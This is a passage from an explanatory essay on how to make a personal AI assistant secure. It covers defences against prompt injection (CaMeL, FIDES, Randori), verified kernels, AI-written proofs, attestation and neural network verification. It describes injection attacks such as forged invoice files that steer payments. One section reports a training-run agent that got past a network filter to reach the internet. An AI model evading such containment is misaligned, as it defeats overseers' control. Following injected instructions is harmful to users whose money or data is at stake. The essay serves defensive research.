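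FIDES shows a similar trade-off. With GPT-4o and no policies, an ordinary agent solved 98.8% of the banking tasks. Under FIDES's policies, the same agent solved 37.5%. FIDES solved more, 52.5%, because it hides untrusted text from the planning model until the model needs it. With the stronger model o1, FIDES solved on average 16% more tasks than the ordinary agent did under the same policies. A better model can find more ways to finish a task within the rules, but it can't finish a task that the rules forbid. AgentDojo counted three attacks as successes against FIDES with its policies on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none had really succeeded.

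### When the plan depends on what the assistant reads

CaMeL is easiest to apply when the request alone determines the steps. If a user asks the assistant to do "the tasks due today in my to-do app", the steps depend on the list, which the privileged model isn't allowed to read. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depended on what the agent read in 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, 10% of its travel tasks and over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. Requests like these are a large part of what people would want a personal AGI for.

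One solution is to limit how much information about the text reaches the planning model. In FIDES, the planning model can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting, or have it choose from a short list of actions. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a list of eight gives an attacker control over at most three bits, enough to pick the wrong action but far too few to write a new instruction. The list has to exist beforehand, so this method still can't handle unexpected kinds of tasks.

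Garby and colleagues' own assistant, Randori, lets its planning model mark a particular piece of outside data, such as the contents of a bill, as trusted in advance. The model first works in a simulated environment and receives the real data only once its program is ready. With GPT-5.2, Randori succeeded in 36 of 48 attempts at banking tasks, about as many as CaMeL without policies. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

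In both failures, the user had asked the assistant to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. This is the same problem as the forged invoice. Removing Randori's ability to trust outside data blocks this attack, but also stops it from paying a genuine bill this way.

A planning model can also undo its own protection by doing what the user asks. In the reruns of CaMeL without policies, the model was given the task "read a file and follow its instructions precisely" and wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose any of those tools.

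Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer meaningful and reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for narrower jobs. For a personal AGI, this would mean many small assistants with separate permissions, and the connections between them would need protection too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents because an injection that one agent picks up from a database can otherwise spread to another that sends email. The extension requires developers to document the format of each tool's output in advance, which would be a lot of work for an assistant with thousands of plugins. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a program before it runs.

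*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, the hardest test so far. Before seeing anything, the privileged model writes a plan that covers every situation it can foresee. These plans average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of each plan is fallbacks that never run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the method keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

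That is better than one might expect from an assistant that plans without seeing the screen, but the protection is also weaker. False content on a web page can't add a new branch to the plan, but it can steer the assistant into the wrong one, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because a policy can be applied to "send £420 to this account" but not to "click here", which could mean anything. They tested extra checks, such as asking another model to confirm what is on the screen, but these only make an attack less likely to succeed. An assistant can therefore have firm limits on where money goes if it pays through a bank's programming interface, but not yet if it clicks through the bank's website.

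## Verified kernels and machine-written proofs beneath the assistant

CaMeL's limits on data flow hold only if nothing else on the computer can interfere with its interpreter. Suppose a criminal has altered the builder's PDF invoice so that it takes over the program that opens it, without any language model having to misread anything. If the criminal's code can get from the PDF reader into the interpreter's memory, it can delete the rule about approved accounts or copy the bank password, regardless of what has been proved about the interpreter.

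The kernel, the core of the operating system, is responsible for preventing this. It gives each program its own memory and controls which files and devices the program can use. Because the kernel has full control of the machine, one exploitable bug in it can expose everything. The kernel is therefore part of the trusted base of any guarantee about an assistant.

### What the seL4 proof covers

In 2009, researchers completed the first machine-checked proof that a whole general-purpose kernel, seL4, does what its specification requires. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does little besides separating programs and passing messages between them. Ordinary programs outside it handle jobs such as storing files. A program can use a piece of memory or a message channel only if it holds a capability for it, which is a token that the kernel stores and programs can't forge.

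The researchers proved that the kernel's C code never does anything its specification rules out. Any property shared by all the behaviours the specification permits therefore holds for the code too, so one can study the simpler specification instead. The team used this result to show that every request a program makes to the kernel eventually finishes. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. According to the seL4 project, its proofs also exclude whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows and memory leaks.

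On such a kernel, the malformed invoice can still take over the PDF reader, which is ordinary unproved software. But if the reader holds capabilities only for the document and for a channel on which it returns text, the worst it can do is return false text, and CaMeL already treats everything from the email as untrusted. This works only if somebody set up the capabilities correctly, because the kernel will also enforce a careless arrangement.

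seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and ran to 200,000 lines, which would make a stack of paper half a metre high. The project took about 25 person-years. Roughly twelve of those went on verifying the kernel itself, and most of the rest on tools and proof libraries.

Twenty-five person-years is a lot of work for 7,500 lines, but every user can share the same kernel. If a person-year costs £200,000, the project would cost £5m, or half a penny each for a billion users. Maintenance may cost more, since changes to the kernel require new proofs.

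seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that remain unproved: the handwritten assembly, the code that starts the machine, and the handling of caches and of the TLB, a chip's store of recent address translations. The team has reviewed these parts by hand. It thinks proofs could in principle cover all of them, but that combining the necessary methods in a single framework is still a significant scientific challenge. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as described.

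### The helicopter trials

The best field test of this approach came from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter, and specialists then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself (Fisher, *DARPA's HACMS Program*). In 2013, a "red team" of professional hackers broke into the helicopter's original software and could have crashed it or diverted it anywhere. They tried again at the end of the programme, while the helicopter was in flight with two test pilots on board (DARPA, 2025). *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the verified software protected the helicopter from attacks in mid-air.

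The trial covered only the attacks that the red team thought of, though few software projects would accept one like it. Besides using seL4, the engineers had redesigned the system's architecture, used safer programming languages and generated the final system automatically from a verified design, so the result doesn't measure how much seL4 contributed on its own.

A personal AGI also faces a different threat. Isolation helps against an attacker who has taken over one program and wants to reach another. If the attacker instead persuades the assistant to misuse a permission it already holds, the kernel will allow the request because the assistant is authorized to make it.

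DARPA has continued this work in its PROVERS programme, under which Collins Aerospace (2025) reported an initial integration of seL4 with its aircraft mission software.

### Vericoding

Besides a kernel, an assistant needs components such as mail software, a password store and payment code, and no company is likely to spend 25 person-years on each. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, want AI to do most of the work. In vericoding, a person writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and its proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the result. Tegmark is one of the researchers, and the scheme follows his earlier proposal with Omohundro.

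The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. Bursuc and colleagues took programming exercises, documentation for mathematical software and older verification benchmarks, removed any existing code and proofs, and used language models to translate many of the specifications between languages. They tested nine standard models on the tasks that passed their quality checks. A model usually had five attempts at a task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. Separate software looked for cheating, such as a command that tells the checker to assume what it is supposed to prove.

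| Language | Type of proof | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Mostly automatic | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | Mostly automatic | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | Written step by step | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Bursuc and colleagues report the right-hand column in their summary, but the column before it is more relevant to someone who relies on one model. The gap between Dafny and Verus also partly reflects a difference in what the proofs establish. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, whereas a Verus proof has to deal with overflow, the fault that broke the three-line payment program. Completing the proof of an existing Dafny program is easier, and the best single model's score on that task rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later.

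Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 43 multi-module software projects and 2,705 specifications in Lean. AI agents had 90 minutes to write the code and proofs for a whole project. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the best current score may be higher.

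GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but this figure overstates how close it came to success. The properties it couldn't prove tended to depend on facts about the whole project, and any one of them could hide a serious bug. The benchmark also mostly leaves out concurrent software, in which several processes run at once. A personal AGI would need such software to read mail while paying a bill.

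### AI agents prove a kernel

Kernels are highly concurrent, and until recently AI could give only limited help with proofs about them. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that two reasoning models recognised a theorem from seL4 but misused one of the project's specialised proof commands. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model small enough to run locally that proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different selection of theorems. In each case the model received relevant definitions and lemmas from the existing project, so people had already done much of the planning.

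In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, in 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for every line of kernel, compared with 27 for seL4. This length matters little when a machine checks the proof. The two researchers were still heavily involved. They laid out the overall approach, helped design the intermediate specifications, and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper.

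The proof covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, including the start-up code, assembly and TLB handling that the seL4 team reviewed by hand. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal description of the RISC-V processor, which is part of the trusted base.

Under their main theorem, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages, however the processor cores interleave their work. The theorem also covers power failures and guarantees that an unverified sandboxed program cannot corrupt the kernel.

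This theorem is a safety property, which means it restricts what the system may do but doesn't require it to do anything, so a computer that never prints anything would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to check that it does produce output. A more important gap for an assistant is that they haven't proved non-interference, the property that one program can't learn anything from another's data. Their theorem protects the kernel from a hijacked PDF reader, but it doesn't rule out the reader learning something from the password store.

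### A correct proof of a wrong program

If AI can write the proofs, the specification becomes the main place for human error. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give an example that comes down to the following program, which should return the largest number in a list:

```
maximum(list):
    must ensure: result ≥ 0
    result := 0
```

Suppose a program is meant to return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least 0. If the program returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, it meets the specification and the proof is correct, but the answer is wrong. Requiring the result to be at least as large as every number in the list would still allow 1,000, and requiring only that the result appear in the list would allow 5. Together, these two requirements leave 7 as the only possible answer. They can't both hold for an empty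 list, so the specification must also exclude empty lists, and every program that calls this one must be proved to pass it a list that isn't empty.

Weak specifications are common in practice. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system for generating Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. On a set of simple exercises, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no requirement about their result. The system was designed to rely on example tests instead, so acceptance meant little more than that the program was well formed and would finish.

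In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, AI agents also write the specification, and every proof has to refer to it, but 11% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another still failed hidden tests. If the checker and compiler work properly, the mistakes are most likely in the specifications, though a failed test doesn't show exactly where a mistake is. People make such mistakes too. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

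One remedy is to test the specification by checking that it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. The first version above would accept 0 as the maximum of 5, 3 and 7, which exposes the fault. This suits a kernel or a password store, because experts can examine a single specification on behalf of everyone. It is harder for the rules that one user sets for her own assistant, because she may be the only person who ever reads them.

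### When the assistant runs on a company's servers

A verified kernel on the user's phone does little for her if her mail and the model are in a data centre. Most personal AGIs will probably run there, as Dots does. The user then needs evidence about a machine that she can't inspect, and remote attestation can provide some:

1. The server's security chip contains a secret key with which it can sign messages.
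2. As the server starts, the chip records a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The chip signs the hash together with an encryption key that belongs to that server.
4. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the hash on a public list. If it finds a match, it encrypts her request so that only that server can read it.

Apple introduced a large system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Willison (2024) was most impressed by Apple's promise to publish the software of every production build and to have users' devices check for it before sending any data. Apple has also released source code for the attestation software (Apple, *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*). The system is meant to keep no user data after a request, give even Apple's engineers no special access, and prevent an attacker from steering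 one person's requests to a compromised server. It uses anonymous authorisation to help prevent such steering (Mortensen, 2025, *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*).

*PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. A user who distrusts Apple gains little from a signature that Apple could produce itself. Apple partly answered this objection in June 2026, when it extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes attestation by at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. But Apple still decides which software its devices will trust.

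A more basic limit of attestation is that it shows which software is running but not whether that software is safe. A mail program with a dangerous bug still has a valid hash. Apple includes everything from the firmware to the application code in its trusted base and relies on outside researchers to find faults in the published software, whereas a formal guarantee would require a proof.

Proof and attestation could work well together. The xv6 theorem concerns one exact sequence of bytes, which a hash can identify. A phone could check that a distant server runs a particular kernel, and either check the proof about that kernel or rely on someone else who had done so. Users could then confirm that OpenAI runs the software it describes, which its promises about Dots gave them no way to do. Some researchers want hardware that refuses to run unproved code. Neither proof nor attestation fully protects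 against someone who tampers with the hardware or infers secrets from side effects such as timing.

Private Cloud Compute also avoids the problem of storing long-term memory, because it discards the data from each request. A personal AGI has to keep information about its user for years, and that information would have to stay on the user's own devices or in storage that only those devices can unlock.

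### The agent that got past a network filter

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and sent questions to a public chatbot. It was trying to identify the writer of a blog post and should have had no access to the live internet. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company's safety case (its argument that the run was safe) had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. An alert reached a human reviewer, but the run didn't stop automatically as it was supposed to. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

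A verified kernel would probably have made no difference. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agent broke into the operating system. The agent found a gap in the network restrictions, and even a correct kernel would have carried its messages because the configuration allowed them.

A proof about the network might have caught the gap. Engineers could have listed every program and service and the connections between them, then required that no chain of connections lead from the agent to the internet. A computer can check this quickly by following the connections. The check would have failed before training began if the list had included the open route, but if the engineers had forgotten that route, the check would have passed and the proof would have rested on the same false assumption as the safety case.

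seL4 makes such an omission less likely within a single machine, because a connection exists only if somebody has granted a capability for it, and software can generate the list from the capabilities. A training system spread over many machines also depends on network equipment that the kernel doesn't control. The requirement itself becomes harder to state once the agent needs some outside access, as a personal AGI does. The proof must then cover a filter that lets some messages through, and somebody has to specify which ones.

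The delay in stopping the run was a separate failure. The xv6 proof doesn't cover liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, such as a stop after an alert. Engineers could prove that an alert automatically cuts the connection, but not that a confused reviewer will act in time.

OpenAI has since added blocking controls at two independent layers and says either one would have prevented the access. It also decided not to resume training that model. The training process had already penalised this behaviour correctly, but the agent had done it anyway.

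## Proving properties of the neural network itself

Training changes what a model tends to do, whereas a proof about the network could cover situations that never arose in training. Researchers can already produce such proofs for some small neural networks, but the properties they prove mostly concern numbers and pixels.

### The standard problem

A verifier is a program that takes a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of safe outputs S, and tries to decide whether f(x) is in S for every x in X. It may prove the property, find an input that violates it (a counterexample), or run out of time.

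For example, X could contain every version of a scanned invoice in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount, and S could contain the outputs that give the total as £420. A proof would mean that a criminal can't change the reading by adding faint speckles to the scan. It would cover only that invoice in that layout.

Most of the networks in this field are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The simplest way to verify such a network is to calculate the range of each unit in turn. Take an input x between 0 and 1, and two identical units:

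```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(x)
y  = h1 − h2
```

The output y is always 0. Interval arithmetic uses only the bounds on h1 and h2, which each lie between 0 and 1, so it puts y between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, or [−1, 1]. That range is correct but useless, because the calculation ignores that both units depend on the same x. In a deep network, this imprecision builds up from layer to layer.

Linear relaxation keeps track of the dependence by bounding each unit with straight-line functions of the input. When x is between 0 and 1, each unit equals x exactly, so y = x − x = 0.

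If x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the ReLU has a kink at zero and no single line fits it. The line (x + 1)/2 lies on or above it, and αx lies on or below it for any slope α from 0 to 1, so y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 0 or α = 1, this bound reaches 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With α = ½, the bound is ½ for every x, and by symmetry y is at least −½. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes.

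These bounds are enough to prove that y stays below 0.6, but not that it stays below 0.1. The verifier can prove the tighter limit by splitting the problem at x = 0. When x ≤ 0 both units give 0, and when x ≥ 0 both give x, so y = 0 in either case. This method, called branch and bound, keeps splitting wherever the bounds are too loose. In larger networks, α,β-CROWN often splits on whether a particular unit is on or off, and it uses weights, the β in its name, to include this information in the bounds.

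### Why exact answers can take so long

A network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on/off combinations of those units. Good bounds let a verifier skip most of them, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network could therefore be adapted to solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them.

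One of these problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". A network can represent this clause, with 1 for true and 0 for false, as

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃).

The value c is 1 if any of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise. To exclude inputs between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. An input that makes every clause 1 and every extra term 0 exists only if the original puzzle has a solution. Finding such an input is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

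Fixing which units are on and off makes the network a linear function, so a computer can quickly check whether a counterexample exists for that pattern. Deciding whether any counterexample exists is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out fast answers for useful networks. Tools have become much faster on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its 186 standard problems originally took from seconds to days each, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

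### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Those results come from an annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 problems (94%) by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to another 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built over two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code, came second, solving 3,108.

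| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Variants of a sentence get the right label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is appropriate across a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 177 of 200 |
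| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one and 150,528 pixels | 18 of 18 |

α,β-CROWN's overall figure of 94% depends heavily on the choice of problems. The sentence classifiers are tiny but account for almost a third of the total, and without them the figure falls to 91%. Some contributors also removed problems that a basic method could solve, so the contest is harder than a random sample would be.

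A network's architecture, as well as its size, can make it hard to verify, as the last three rows show. The vision transformers have far fewer parameters than VGGNet-16, but α,β-CROWN failed on them more often. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each part of the input should affect the others. Attention multiplies varying quantities together, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The contest's transformers were simplified, with only two or three layers, and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

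Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence, because the contributors had removed most problems with counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably have scored just as well. ACT also received ten penalties for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples elsewhere in the contest.

Such errors matter because these verifiers aren't required to produce proofs that a proof checker could confirm. Ladner and colleagues call requiring such proofs a longer-term goal. Until then, the whole verifier has to be trusted, and even α,β-CROWN received one penalty. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, while the networks run with rounded ones. A similar mismatch broke the payment program.

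Training a network to be easier to verify can help, but tends to reduce its accuracy. One of the contest's image classifiers trained this way labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66% as correct under pixel changes of up to 2/255. For a comparable network built to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%.

Frontier language models are much larger than any network in the contest. Their developers rarely publish parameter counts now, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. That is about 1,300 times as many as VGGNet-16 and over two million times as many as the vision transformers. A language model also runs once for every token it writes and adds that token to its next input, so the bounds would have to stay useful over hundreds of runs. ZonoGPT, which Ladner and colleagues cite, is a 2026 attempt to move towards verifying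 large GPT models.

### Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

α,β-CROWN doesn't need to know what method a network has learned. An alternative is to work out the method first and use it to shorten the proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm that people can understand, and Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied it to verification in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

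Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The models learned to give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it and then copy what they attend to, so they usually output the largest number.

For a model with 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, one way to prove a minimum value for its average accuracy over all of them is to run it on each one. Knowing how the model is built shortens the calculation. The model must be right on an input with four different numbers if it is right on a set of related inputs that each contain at most three. Using more knowledge of the method the model learned shortens the calculation further but weakens the guarantee.

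| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the learned method to group cases | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second row shows a large saving in computation, which grows with the length of the list. Each extra number makes the full check at least 64 times longer, while the shortcut's computation grows only with the square of the list's length. But even for a task a programmer could code in one line, the shortest proofs guarantee much less accuracy than the model actually has.

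Gross and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to what they call compounding structureless noise. Their account of the method the network learned is nearly right, but small parts of the network don't fit it. A hundred independent errors of 0.01 in either direction typically add up to about 0.1. A proof that can't assume the errors are independent must allow for all of them having the same sign, for a total of 1. When such errors pass through several matrices, the worst case can be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. For this kind of reason, one of their shorter proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

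Later work has extended the method, though still mainly to toy problems. The first models studied had no multilayer perceptron (MLP), a component that holds many of the parameters in an ordinary transformer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains and formally analyses the MLP in a model that adds numbers the way a clock adds hours. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof.

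*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main obstacle to using larger models. It proposes starting from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the original model's activity using features shared across that model's layers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automating an earlier step, which is finding the circuits in a network that carry out a task, with provable guarantees.

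AI could plausibly remove the need for handwritten proofs, as it largely did for the xv6 kernel. The noise is a more serious problem, because more labour doesn't help if there is no short explanation for why the errors usually cancel out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there often isn't one.

### What the probability in a certificate refers to

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might relax the worst-case requirement and accept heuristic guarantees about typical cases. Other methods already give probabilistic certificates, which guarantee that a property holds with at least a certain probability. The usefulness of such a certificate to a user depends on what is random.

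The compact proofs bound the model's accuracy on inputs chosen uniformly at random. A guarantee of 95.3% means that the model answers correctly on at least that share of all possible lists. It allows mistakes on up to 4.7% of them, and an attacker who can choose the list will look for one of those.

Conformal prediction, which two tools in the 2026 competition offer, bases its guarantee on a sample of past cases. Suppose engineers measure how badly an assistant misreads each of 999 invoices. If the next invoice is drawn at random from the same source, the chance that the assistant misreads it worse than all 999 is at most 1 in 1,000. This method doesn't require access to the network's weights, so it can work for a language model of any size. But like a test on sample invoices, it provides no guarantee for forged ones.

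A third possibility is to calculate probabilities for the text itself, as in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025). A language model gives every possible next token a probability and usually picks one at random, so its possible replies to a prompt form a branching tree. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express requirements about this tree, such as that the chance of an account number appearing within the next 20 tokens must be below 1%.

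With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible replies of 20 tokens, far too many to check. A checker might instead follow only the most likely tokens at each step, enough to cover 95% of the probability. After 20 steps, those branches contain 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the total probability. Without other information about the remaining 64%, the checker has to count all of it as a possible violation.

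Even a complete search would apply to only one prompt. If an attacker adds a sentence to an email, the assistant receives a different prompt and the calculation has to start again. If the developer sets the model to always choose the most likely token, its replies are no longer random, so the chance of a harmful reply to a given prompt is either 0 or 1.

A user would rather know the chance that her assistant pays a criminal this year. Calculating that would require knowing which messages she will receive, including those from people trying to make the assistant fail.

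### Saying what the network must not do

Even if better algorithms and faster computers solved the problem of size, the verifier would still need a definition of the safe outputs S. Engineers can write one for ACAS Xu because the inputs are physical quantities, such as the distance to another aircraft. For example, the network must not report that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

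Some requirements on text are just as easy to define. For example, "The reply never contains the user's card number" is a rule about strings of characters. But ordinary software can enforce this rule by scanning each reply before sending it, so there is little need to prove that the network follows it.

"The assistant does not deceive the user" is much harder to specify, and no one has a formula over tokens for it. The sentence "I have paid the builder" is true only after the payment, so the same tokens can be safe or unsafe depending on when the assistant outputs them. A definition would have to refer to the state of the world, and probably also to what the user will conclude, because a true statement can mislead her.

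The competition's sentence classifiers show how much can be lost when researchers state a property in terms of geometry instead of meaning. The classifiers decide, for example, whether a user is asking if she is talking to a robot. To build the test problems, researchers took a sentence, generated variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing, and used a language model to turn each variant into a point described by 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the points. The task was to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly.

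α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these problems, but in 662 of them the answer was a counterexample. Where the property does hold, the proof still covers only the box. A new way of phrasing the question may fall outside it, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The language model that produces the numbers is outside the proof altogether.

A second network can also define what is safe. In one set of competition problems, one network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong about where the vehicle appears. A learned deception detector would have the same weakness, because an assistant that provably satisfied it might still deceive its user in ways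 the detector misses.

### Turning what a network knows into code

As an alternative, Tegmark proposes training neural networks but not deploying them. He and Omohundro argue that networks have an advantage because of how they learn. A small change to a network's weights produces a small change in its error, so training can improve it gradually, whereas a small change to an ordinary program often breaks it. Tegmark and Omohundro say that after training, conventional code could run the algorithm the network learned without losing performance, and people could prove properties of that code.

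An AI could write down what it knows as code, or another AI could analyse its weights and write the code. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that the first method might require an AI already at the level of AGI, in which case the safe version would arrive after the dangerous one. Tegmark (2025) is more optimistic in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, where he conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge. He points out that cats can't write any of their knowledge as code, while people can write a modest part of it.

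This comparison is suggestive but not strong evidence. Intelligent people still can't write a program that recognises a friend's handwriting the way they do, and it isn't clear that greater intelligence would change this.

The toy models offer better support. Once researchers understand how a transformer finds the largest of four numbers, they can replace it with one line of code that is always right. The noise that weakened the compact proofs no longer matters, because nobody has to prove that the code matches the network. AI systems can also write a growing range of programs from a specification and prove that they meet it.

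But people already knew how to program the toy tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code, and a personal AGI needs these abilities. Their example of a test for extraction is much more modest, requiring only that a sorting algorithm be recovered from a network trained to sort lists. Tegmark also says his team is verifying the messaging app Signal, but people designed that software, so success wouldn't show that anyone can extract what a language model has learned.

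The main uncertainty is whether knowledge of language can be compressed into code that people can reason about. A program that reads any invoice would have to handle many layouts, abbreviations and mistakes, and might be as hard to analyse as the network it replaced. Proving that it reads invoices correctly would also require defining what a correct reading is. For now, a partial version is more realistic, in which proved code handles the payments and an unproved network still reads the mail.

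Omohundro considers formal proof essential to AI safety, but he agrees that proving properties of transformers directly "isn't likely to be practical". He wrote this in reply to a video that called formal methods overrated, while pointing to successful proofs about simpler networks. He said this was why his papers with Tegmark and with Dalrymple focus on gatekeepers, which do not require proofs about the network itself.

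## Hardware that runs only proved code

A gatekeeper protects nobody if a program can go around it or the computer's owner can switch it off. In their 2023 proposal, Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to build the check into the chip, which would refuse to run any program that lacks an acceptable proof. Besides proof-carrying code, they use two terms:

- Provably compliant hardware is a physical device that provably meets a specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the right key and a graphics processor (GPU) that refuses to run anything except proof-carrying code.
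- A provably compliant system is any combination of hardware, software and social arrangements that provably meets a specification.

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in his 1998 thesis. People had begun to run code from strangers, such as the scripts in web pages. A proof sent with the code would let the receiving computer check that the code was safe. The early proofs covered basic properties, for example that a program never treats an ordinary number as a memory address.

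Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs of much more demanding properties than those in Necula's scheme, and they want a global industry standard that requires powerful chips and operating systems to check these proofs, with specifications that match the risk. Necula's scheme has the receiver check a stranger's code for her own protection, while the proposed standard would also have her chip check her own code to protect everyone else. The hardest objections to the proposal come from this change.

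### One program, from specification to execution

Suppose a user wants a bill-paying program for her phone. The chip enforces two rules: payments go only to accounts she has approved, and they total at most £1,000 a month. An AI she knows nothing about writes this program, which counts in whole pounds:

```
pay(account, amount):
    if account in approved and 0 < amount ≤ 1000 − spent:
        spent := spent + amount
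        send(account, amount)
```

The variable `spent` holds the month's total so far, and the phone resets it to zero when a new month begins. The program then goes through these steps:

1. The AI writes a proof. Let s be the value of `spent` before a call, with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1000. If the test fails, the program sends nothing and s stays the same. If the test passes, the amount is at most 1000 − s, so the new total is at most 1000, and the account is on the approved list.
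2. The AI sends the code and the proof to the phone.
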